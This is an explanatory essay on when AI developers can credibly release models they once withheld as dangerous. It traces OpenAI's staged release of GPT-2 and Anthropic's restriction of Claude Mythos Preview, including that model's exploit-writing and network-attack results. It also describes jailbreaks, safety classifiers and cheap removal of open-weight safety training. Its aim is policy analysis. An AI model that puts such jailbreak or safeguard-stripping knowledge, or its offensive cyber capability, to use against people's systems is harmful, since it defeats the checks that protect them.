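# Withholding AI models judged dangerous and releasing them later: what makes the change credible

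## Withholding a model, and what would justify releasing it later

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually offer a new model to customers soon after they finish it. Withholding, which is less common, means keeping a finished model from the general public because its developer judges that it could do serious harm in the wrong hands. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, to selected organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months later the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic released, suspended and restored Fable 5 in June and July.

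A reversal that quick may be justified, or it may mean that the company overstated the original danger or gave in to commercial pressure. Outsiders would need evidence beyond the announcement to tell which.

### The ways to release a model

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of release: fully closed; released in stages; hosted, with access through a website or app; accessible through an API, which lets customers' own programs send requests to the model; downloadable; and fully open, with the training data and code included. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, and based the scale on systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

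Under the tightest restriction, only the developer's staff use the model. Internal use still carries some risk, because staff connect the model to the company's systems. Before letting employees use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure, according to its *System Card* (2026).

The next step outward is restricted access, where only approved people or organisations may use the model, under conditions. One form is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with some of its safeguards lifted. The step after that is general release of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Any customer can send it requests, but the developer can still monitor those requests, tighten the rules or cut people off. The furthest step is open weights, where the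 developer publishes the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes this step as irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why hosting a model makes so much difference. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who publishes the information cannot release just enough of it for the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried to do this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the final piece of code that generates replies. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and could use the whole model. Hosting lets people use the tool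 without having the information, so the developer can control who uses the model and for what, and can prevent users from removing its restrictions by retraining it.

Restricted access is less dependable once a model's weights are in circulation. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

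One underlying model can also sit at two points on the scale. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone. It offered the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For later models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs security teams and life scientists to separate verification programmes. So it is often more useful to ask who can use which capabilities than whether a model has been released. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, decide who gets which capabilities.

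Keeping a model closed also has drawbacks. Solaiman stresses that it concentrates power in a few rich companies and makes it harder for outsiders to audit those companies' models.

### Capabilities, safeguards and added risk

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program's code and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the program. Many capabilities are dual-use. A bank's security team and a criminal gang, for example, may want the same help.

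A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm. Developers monitor how customers use a model and train it to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests or answers and block or reroute them. For instance, when one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

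A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks, so thousands of people can use one that a single person found. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. "Safe for general release" therefore means safe to some degree, against attackers with an assumed level of skill and patience.

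Uplift is the help a model gives someone in causing harm, beyond what they could get elsewhere, for example from a search engine. Similarly, the marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that existing research could not establish its size for open models. They also attributed part of the disagreement over misuse to researchers having studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

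### Three claims behind a wider release

When a developer withholds a model and later offers it, or one like it, to everyone, the safety case for doing so contains three claims that outsiders can check separately:

1. The danger was real when the developer withheld the model.
2. Something relevant to that danger has changed since.
3. The change is large enough.

Once a release is under way, it is easy to overlook whether the original danger was real. If it wasn't, the new safeguards had nothing to fix, and the original announcement was a mistake or an advertisement. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions observers who saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. The best answer to that suspicion is an independent test of the model's capabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber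 Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites British and American government evaluations that found Mythos Preview's hacking abilities well ahead of those of earlier or publicly available models. The British test networks had no active defenders, however, so the results are stronger evidence of the model's capability than of the harm its release would have caused.

To show that something has changed since it withheld a model, a developer needs a baseline for comparison. That baseline is harder to establish when the decision to withhold rested on judgment rather than a published rule. Anthropic stated that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, so there was no ready-made rule for ending the restriction. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), made wider release conditional on progress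 on safeguards but gave no figure for how much progress was needed.

For the size of the change, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a calculation. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The developer estimates three quantities:

- R₀, the existing risk if it does not deploy the model;
- R₁, the risk if it deploys the model without safeguards;
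- R₂, the risk if it deploys the model with safeguards, given how much effort testers needed to get past them.

The risk that the release adds is R₂ − R₀, which might be measured in expected deaths or financial damage per year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 100 without a release (R₀), 160 if the bare model is released (R₁) and 110 if it is released with safeguards (R₂). The safeguards then remove 50 of the 60 units that the bare model would have added, but the release still adds 10. A developer who reports only the reduction of 50 has shown that the safeguards lower the risk, but not that they lower it enough. Whether 10 is acceptable can't be decided by this arithmetic alone, and in practice all three estimates are likely to be rough.

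### What could have changed

Anthropic cited better safeguards as the change for Fable 5. Such a claim needs a record of skilled outsiders trying to break the finished system, including how long they had and how far they got. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, argues for rigorous evaluation of this kind in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. This evaluation is important because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that safeguards had improved but attackers still got past them at a high rate. Better safeguards are a much weaker argument for releasing open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can strip the safeguards out. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

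Alternatively, the risk may have proved smaller than the developer feared. The obvious way to test this is an experiment in which some people attempt a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model and others attempt it without. Records of real use can help, but a few months without incidents under restricted access are weak evidence, because the developer gave access only to people it trusted.

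Defenders may also have used the time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that restrictions on models' capabilities will become less feasible and less effective over time, which makes preparation more important. It adds that preparation usually benefits from deliberate planning. The case for release therefore depends on whether defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, and the passing of months is only weak evidence that they have.

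Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to measure this for Mythos Preview by comparing firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose which firms got the model, and the data do not show whether users installed the patches. The study appeared in November 2026, too late to inform the release of Fable 5.

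Continued withholding may protect nobody if other developers now offer the same capability. Establishing that they do requires a side-by-side test against products that attackers can obtain, with those products' safeguards switched on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That forecast was a good reason for defenders to hurry, but it was not enough to justify release, because the rivals' models had not yet arrived. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for this situation. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only after it confirms that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe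 harm.

When a competitor releases a dangerous model, R₀ rises, so a developer's next release adds less risk, even though the model itself is as dangerous as before. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that developers who use existing models as their baseline could produce exponential growth in total risk. Ten successive releases that each raised existing risk by 5%, for example, would together raise it by 63%. The baseline can also be temporary, since a rival may withdraw its hosted model after a developer has matched it with open weights that cannot be recalled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm an open model will do later, because users can train it further and weaken its protections.

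The remaining possible justification is that the model's benefits proved larger than expected. The danger would be the same, but people might reasonably accept more risk. The developer would need to show that restricted access could not deliver those benefits. If the main benefit is to biomedical research, for example, the developer can admit more biologists to a trusted access programme without opening the model to everyone. Someone must also weigh the benefits to one group against the risks to another, and a company that earns money from the release is badly placed to do that alone.

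### Reasons that are not evidence of safety

Developers have reasons other than reduced risk to widen access. General release brings in revenue. Computing capacity also varies over time, so the breadth of a launch may depend more on the supply of hardware than on the level of risk. After releasing Fable 5, for example, Anthropic planned to remove it from its subscription plans within two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. A rival's launch or a government can also push a company to widen access.

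Withholding can also have mixed motives. Shevlane notes that OpenAI kept GPT-3, its 2020 language model, behind a controlled interface partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about uses such as mass-produced disinformation. A commercial motive neither supports nor refutes a safety argument, so the three claims have to be justified without it.

A developer can also make a model releasable by lowering its standard for release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks, which state how the companies will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the company's account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. These percentages deserve some caution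 because language models did much of the coding, no second person coded independently, and Zhu counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening.

A developer may revise its safety rules to make them stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds, and that the company described its new measures as a tightening. Still, if a model fails an old test and passes a new one, the model itself has not changed, so only the reasons for changing the test can show whether releasing it makes sense.

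### Why compare AI models with drugs

Drug regulators have made decisions of this kind for decades, and the outcomes of many are on record. In the United States, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it is still required to run further trials. A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) attaches conditions to a risky drug, such as patient registries or certified prescribers. Some drugs have left the market and returned under restrictions. In all these cases a public authority controls whether and how the drug is sold, but there is mostly no such authority when an AI developer reviews its own decision.

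The comparison is limited because drugs do not face intelligent adversaries. If a careful trial finds that a drug harms one patient in a thousand, the figure should hold roughly for similar patients next year. But a safeguard that has withstood a thousand hours of attack can fail the day after somebody publishes a new jailbreak, so a test result for an AI model goes out of date in a way that a drug trial result usually does not.

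Most of the harm from a drug also falls on the person who takes it. There are exceptions, such as injury to an unborn child or pills that end up with someone else, but a patient can generally discuss the risk with a doctor and decide whether to accept it. When someone misuses an AI model for a cyberattack, most of the victims never agreed to the risk. Customers' eagerness for a new model therefore can't count as much in deciding whether to release it as patients' willingness to accept danger does in decisions about drugs.

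## GPT-2, withheld in February 2019 and released by November

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld most of it. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could write several more paragraphs in a matching style, and they often made sense.

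In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked posts on social media, and create spam or phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

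In its announcement, OpenAI described the decision to withhold GPT-2 as an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Later accounts often quote OpenAI as calling the model "too dangerous to release", but the announcement does not contain that phrase. OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

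The evidence of danger was thin. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand, and even on familiar topics the model produced a reasonable text only about half the time. The closest OpenAI came to demonstrating misuse was reporting that it could retrain the model on Amazon reviews to write new ones with a chosen star rating. The announcement reported no test of whether a spammer or propagandist would gain anything from the model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later acknowledged in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (2024), that the team had not run enough experiments to justify its concern about each misuse. It had run none to support the claim about impersonation, for example.

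### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, under which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
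| May | 355M | 23% | Much less risky than the full model; many groups could already train one like it |
| August | 774M | 50% | No malicious use found; several beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5B | 100% | Little gain in credibility over 774M; no strong evidence of misuse; completion of the plan |

Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and a model with more of them is generally more capable. (OpenAI's earlier posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M.)

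Alongside the May release, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with outside partners and published a large set of sample outputs so that other researchers could work on detecting machine-written text. It listed the factors behind its decision but gave no figures for them. They included how easily people could use each size, how soon others might replicate it and how strong the demand was for good uses.

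By August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months unless evidence of harm turned up, whereas in February it had withheld GPT-2 without such evidence. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change the plan, but it did not specify what finding would be bad enough to stop the release.

### What the tests measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, one of OpenAI's four research partners, asked people to judge the credibility of news articles. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a disinformation team, a person generated the texts and periodically selected some to show. The study therefore measured the model and an editor together, but not how many drafts the editor discarded. Saving that labour is much of what a propagandist would want from a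 better model. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, in the same post that announced the release of a version twice as large as the previous one.

For the November decision, Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain of 0.19 points between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But OpenAI itself had released the 774M model less than three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, the largest OpenAI had published before August. If a developer releases models in small steps and compares each only with the one before, the gains will tend to look small.

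In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but reported that current methods reached only the low to mid 90s, and less once someone had retrained the model. Its own detector, released in November, caught about 95% of the full model's text. To see why that falls short, suppose that 10,000 of a website's million posts are machine-written and that a detector judges 95% of posts of either kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

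OpenAI agreed that 95% accuracy was not enough for a detector to be used alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment, information about where a text came from, and public education. It had never made a particular accuracy a condition of release. One of its reasons for publishing the model was that researchers could use it to improve detection, though it admitted that publishing the detector would also help people evade detection.

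A third line of work came from the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, where researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This established that extremists could adapt the model, though they might not bother, since they already had people to write for them. The remaining partners, at the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias in the model's output and how to detect text from retrained versions.

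The small gain in credibility was the only one of these findings that supported release, so much of the case for release depended on what had happened to the models that were already public.

### "No strong evidence of misuse so far"

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so and no instances of misuse. It had said much the same in August. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), it had also found by then that people were using the smaller versions to complete code, correct grammar and develop medical question-answering systems.

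OpenAI's report of no misuse is stronger evidence the more likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. An observer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that somebody is misusing the smaller models. If OpenAI would notice such misuse 90% of the time, a report of none should lower that estimate to about 9%. If OpenAI would notice it only 20% of the time, the same report should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

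OpenAI was probably closer to the second position. People downloaded the models and ran them on their own machines, so OpenAI had no customer requests to inspect. It could search public forums for suspicious text, but its own research had found such text hard to detect. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A careful propagandist who used the 355M model to draft a few hundred posts would very likely have escaped attention. A crude campaign that flooded a large platform with machine-written text would have been harder to miss, so the failure to find one was some evidence that none had occurred.

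The inference from the smaller models to the largest is weaker still. The public had never had OpenAI's 1.5B model, so there was no public misuse of it to observe. Concluding that it was safe because the 774M model had caused no visible trouble means assuming that nothing important changes between the two sizes. The credibility scores gave OpenAI some support for that assumption. But OpenAI also believed that misuse would become more likely as output became more reliable and coherent, and in May it had singled out the full model for how easily it produced coherent text. The 774M model had also been public for less than three months, and criminals may need longer than that to build a new tool into their work.

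In hindsight, the conclusion was right about GPT-2. Clark found that all the feared misuses eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and that they had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. He thought misuse at scale also required simple interfaces such as ChatGPT, because few malicious actors had the skills of an AI lab. Seeing little misuse of one generation of models over nine months was therefore weak evidence about the next generation.

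OpenAI gave another reason for the final release, unrelated to misuse. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI had kept to its existing plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Finishing an experiment has some value, but wanting to complete a schedule is not evidence that its last step is safe. The plan also dated from May, three months after OpenAI decided to withhold the model.

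### The replications

OpenAI had expected others to reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. How much this weakened the case for withholding the model depended on whether any of them published the result.

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced on Twitter that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. His model turned out to be far weaker than the original. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy gave its scores for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on three standard tests. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, for about a week,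 but differences in the training set-up had spoiled the result, and he doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. The episode is evidence that an appeal to shared norms could persuade someone who had little to lose by giving way. It also shows that a model announced as a replication may perform much worse than the original.

Shortly after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they published a 1.5B model, including its weights, that scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They had no previous experience with language models and adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They estimated that the computing, which Google supplied, cost about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's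 strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, which it wasn't, and that large language models were the best tools for spotting text from other such models. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the replication as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

OpenAI claimed in February only that withholding GPT-2 would gain time, and the Brown students' model limited that time to roughly six months. For a model like GPT-2, how soon one group is willing to publish a copy matters more than how many groups can train one, because nobody can recall published weights. Once the Brown model was out, continued withholding mainly kept OpenAI's version from people who could get a similar one elsewhere, so releasing it would add less risk than before. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate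 students goes viral* (2023) described new interest in the students' training dataset, OpenWebText, during the chatbot boom.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to replicate it, because they saw OpenAI depart from the norm of openness and wanted to prove it wrong. The subtitle of the Brown post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits that explanation, though it can't be tested. Clark also doubts that control could have lasted. He estimated that a training run costing at most $100,000 in 2019 would have cost $500 or less by 2024.

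### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal

Early opinion divided largely by profession. CSET recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold the model as a deliberate effort to create hype, and felt that it damaged academic openness and made the results harder to verify. People working on AI policy mostly approved, even those who did not think GPT-2 was especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

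Critics charged that OpenAI had hurt its credibility by making a weak case. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but told MIT Technology Review that he would "question whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cohen argued that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Clark's later verdict is perhaps the most damaging, since he had helped to make the original case. He wrote that the shortage of experiments "made it harder to trust or understand our mental model", and concluded that strong claims demand strong evidence.

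Defenders of the staged release argued that somebody had to practise before the stakes rose. In 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called the release "a useful experiment". CSET, in its retrospective, judged the discussion "a step in the right direction". Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought staging achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but said it "sets a precedent for future projects".

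There is some evidence that withholding GPT-2 set a precedent. In 2019 the Allen Institute and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, and Hugging Face also adopted staged release. AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. Withholding GPT-2 was a rehearsal that required little sacrifice, since it delayed a modest model by nine months, but developers mostly did not go on to withhold later models. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

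### The comparison in 2026

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 invited comparison with GPT-2. The Decoder recalled that the industry had been dismissive in 2019, but argued that "this time there's real evidence on the table". Anthropic had reported that the model found thousands of serious software flaws. The developer Simon Willison said such announcements are very good at generating publicity, but thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified. Clark was involved again, having co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

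Most of the evidence that The Decoder cited came from Anthropic itself, so the suspicion of self-promotion did not disappear. But outsiders could check Anthropic's claim more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic said its model had found specific flaws in specific programs, which the people who maintain those programs could verify. OpenAI had predicted what strangers would do with fluent text, and no one could verify that in February 2019.

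## Claude Mythos Preview, restricted to selected organisations in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not sell it to the public. Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking; according to Mosk, that skill came with better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work unsupervised. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could work out how to exploit them. The company expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the harm to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

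Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to restrict access largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. The company rated catastrophic risk as low under its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it assessed chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up research. That assessment did not cover customers who use the model to attack other people's computers, which helps to explain why the restriction had no basis in the policy.

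Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software. The project had twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the partners had fixed.

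### The condition for wider release

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to offer other Mythos-class models to everyone. It said it first needed "to make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new ones on an upcoming Claude Opus model, which was less capable and so less dangerous if the safeguards failed.

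Starting with a weaker model is sensible because the developer learns how often a classifier blocks honest programmers, and which jailbreaks get through, while a failure would do less harm. The test is incomplete, though, because skilled attackers have less reason to spend weeks trying to jailbreak a model that can do less for them.

Outsiders could check little of this condition beyond the order of events. Anthropic gave no figure for the progress it needed, and it did not say which outputs the safeguards had to block, how many failures it would tolerate or who would do the testing. It released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. By 22 May it had opened a scheme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals, so some version of them was evidently in use by then.

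In later posts Anthropic stated the condition more strongly but made it no easier to measure. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model, and that it needed "far stronger" ones. On 2 June it called for "highly robust safeguards" that it had "yet to develop". It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The condition was too vague for a reader to tell whether the safeguards were nearly finished when Anthropic wrote the June post or the company had come to accept weaker ones. The condition also did not depend on how many of the flaws anyone had repaired.

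### The evidence of danger

Anthropic described three of the model's discoveries in its announcement. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It combined several flaws in the core of the Linux operating system so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had already fixed all three. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal nothing about a document but let the company prove later that it had written the document by that date.

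In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) found the OpenBSD fix in the public record. The fix was dated 25 March, and the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old.

Defenders mostly need to find flaws, but attackers also need working exploits. Anthropic's most striking figures are for exploits. Willison quotes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further cases.

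The main independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In its exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack.

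The institute had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked many common security tools, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site.

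A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The research group Epoch AI says testers had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and the stronger one that partners received in April. The institute's first figures therefore probably understate the capabilities of the partners' version.

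Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released to the public in April, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. On ExploitBench, one of the harder tests, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models of the time. Anthropic supported the test's development.

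### Could cheaper models do the same?

The best-known challenge came within two days of the announcement, from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weights model reconstructed the whole problem from a single request, while another classified the code as secure.

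If anyone can download a model that does this, restricting Mythos Preview protects much less than Anthropic implied. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that several prominent sceptics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, cited the result.

But Fort had done an important part of the work before the models started. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and he had shown the models the right function and told them what it was for. He was open about this, and argued that a well-designed search system could narrow down the code instead.

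A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models on both versions, running each model three times per version. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, three models still reported a flaw in all three runs, two did so in some runs, and one never did. If a model reports a flaw equally often in both versions, its reports can't be used to tell faulty code from repaired code.

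The small models did less well at exploitation. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos Preview had to deliver more code than the flaw let through at once, so it split the attack across 15 network requests. None of Fort's models proposed this. Several suggested other workarounds, but Fort did not test them.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a more telling case for the sceptics because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised several false alarms, as Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported. He saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort added that AISLE found six confirmed flaws in curl after Mythos Preview's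 scan. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* also counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. Fort has a product to sell, but others can check these figures against public records. The records do not include flaws that either company has found but not yet published.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but could not tell how far it surpassed earlier models at the same cost. Project Glasswing had sharply increased spending as well as introducing a new model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them at that scale. Epoch AI saw a clearer advantage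 in Mythos Preview's fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

The sceptics have therefore weakened the claim about finding flaws much more than the claim about exploiting them. The case for restriction depends mostly on the claim about exploiting flaws, because a flaw does no harm until someone exploits it.

### The model and the system around it

Another objection is that Anthropic restricted the wrong thing. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that the ability to attack belongs to a whole system, which includes the model, the software that directs it and the way people test it. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and set a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to find them. With a full set of supporting tools, including search patterns, a handmade collection of exploits and a program that detects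 crashes, the system found all nine. Without the handmade parts, the same model triggered no crashes, though it identified the right line of code for two of the weaknesses.

On its own, this experiment provides little evidence about the danger of small models, because people had built most of the skill into the tools. Riegler and colleagues also describe a much larger project, AgentFlow, which automatically improved the software around an open-weights model. Running on 192 graphics processors for a week, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, two of them critical. The browser's maker confirmed all ten.

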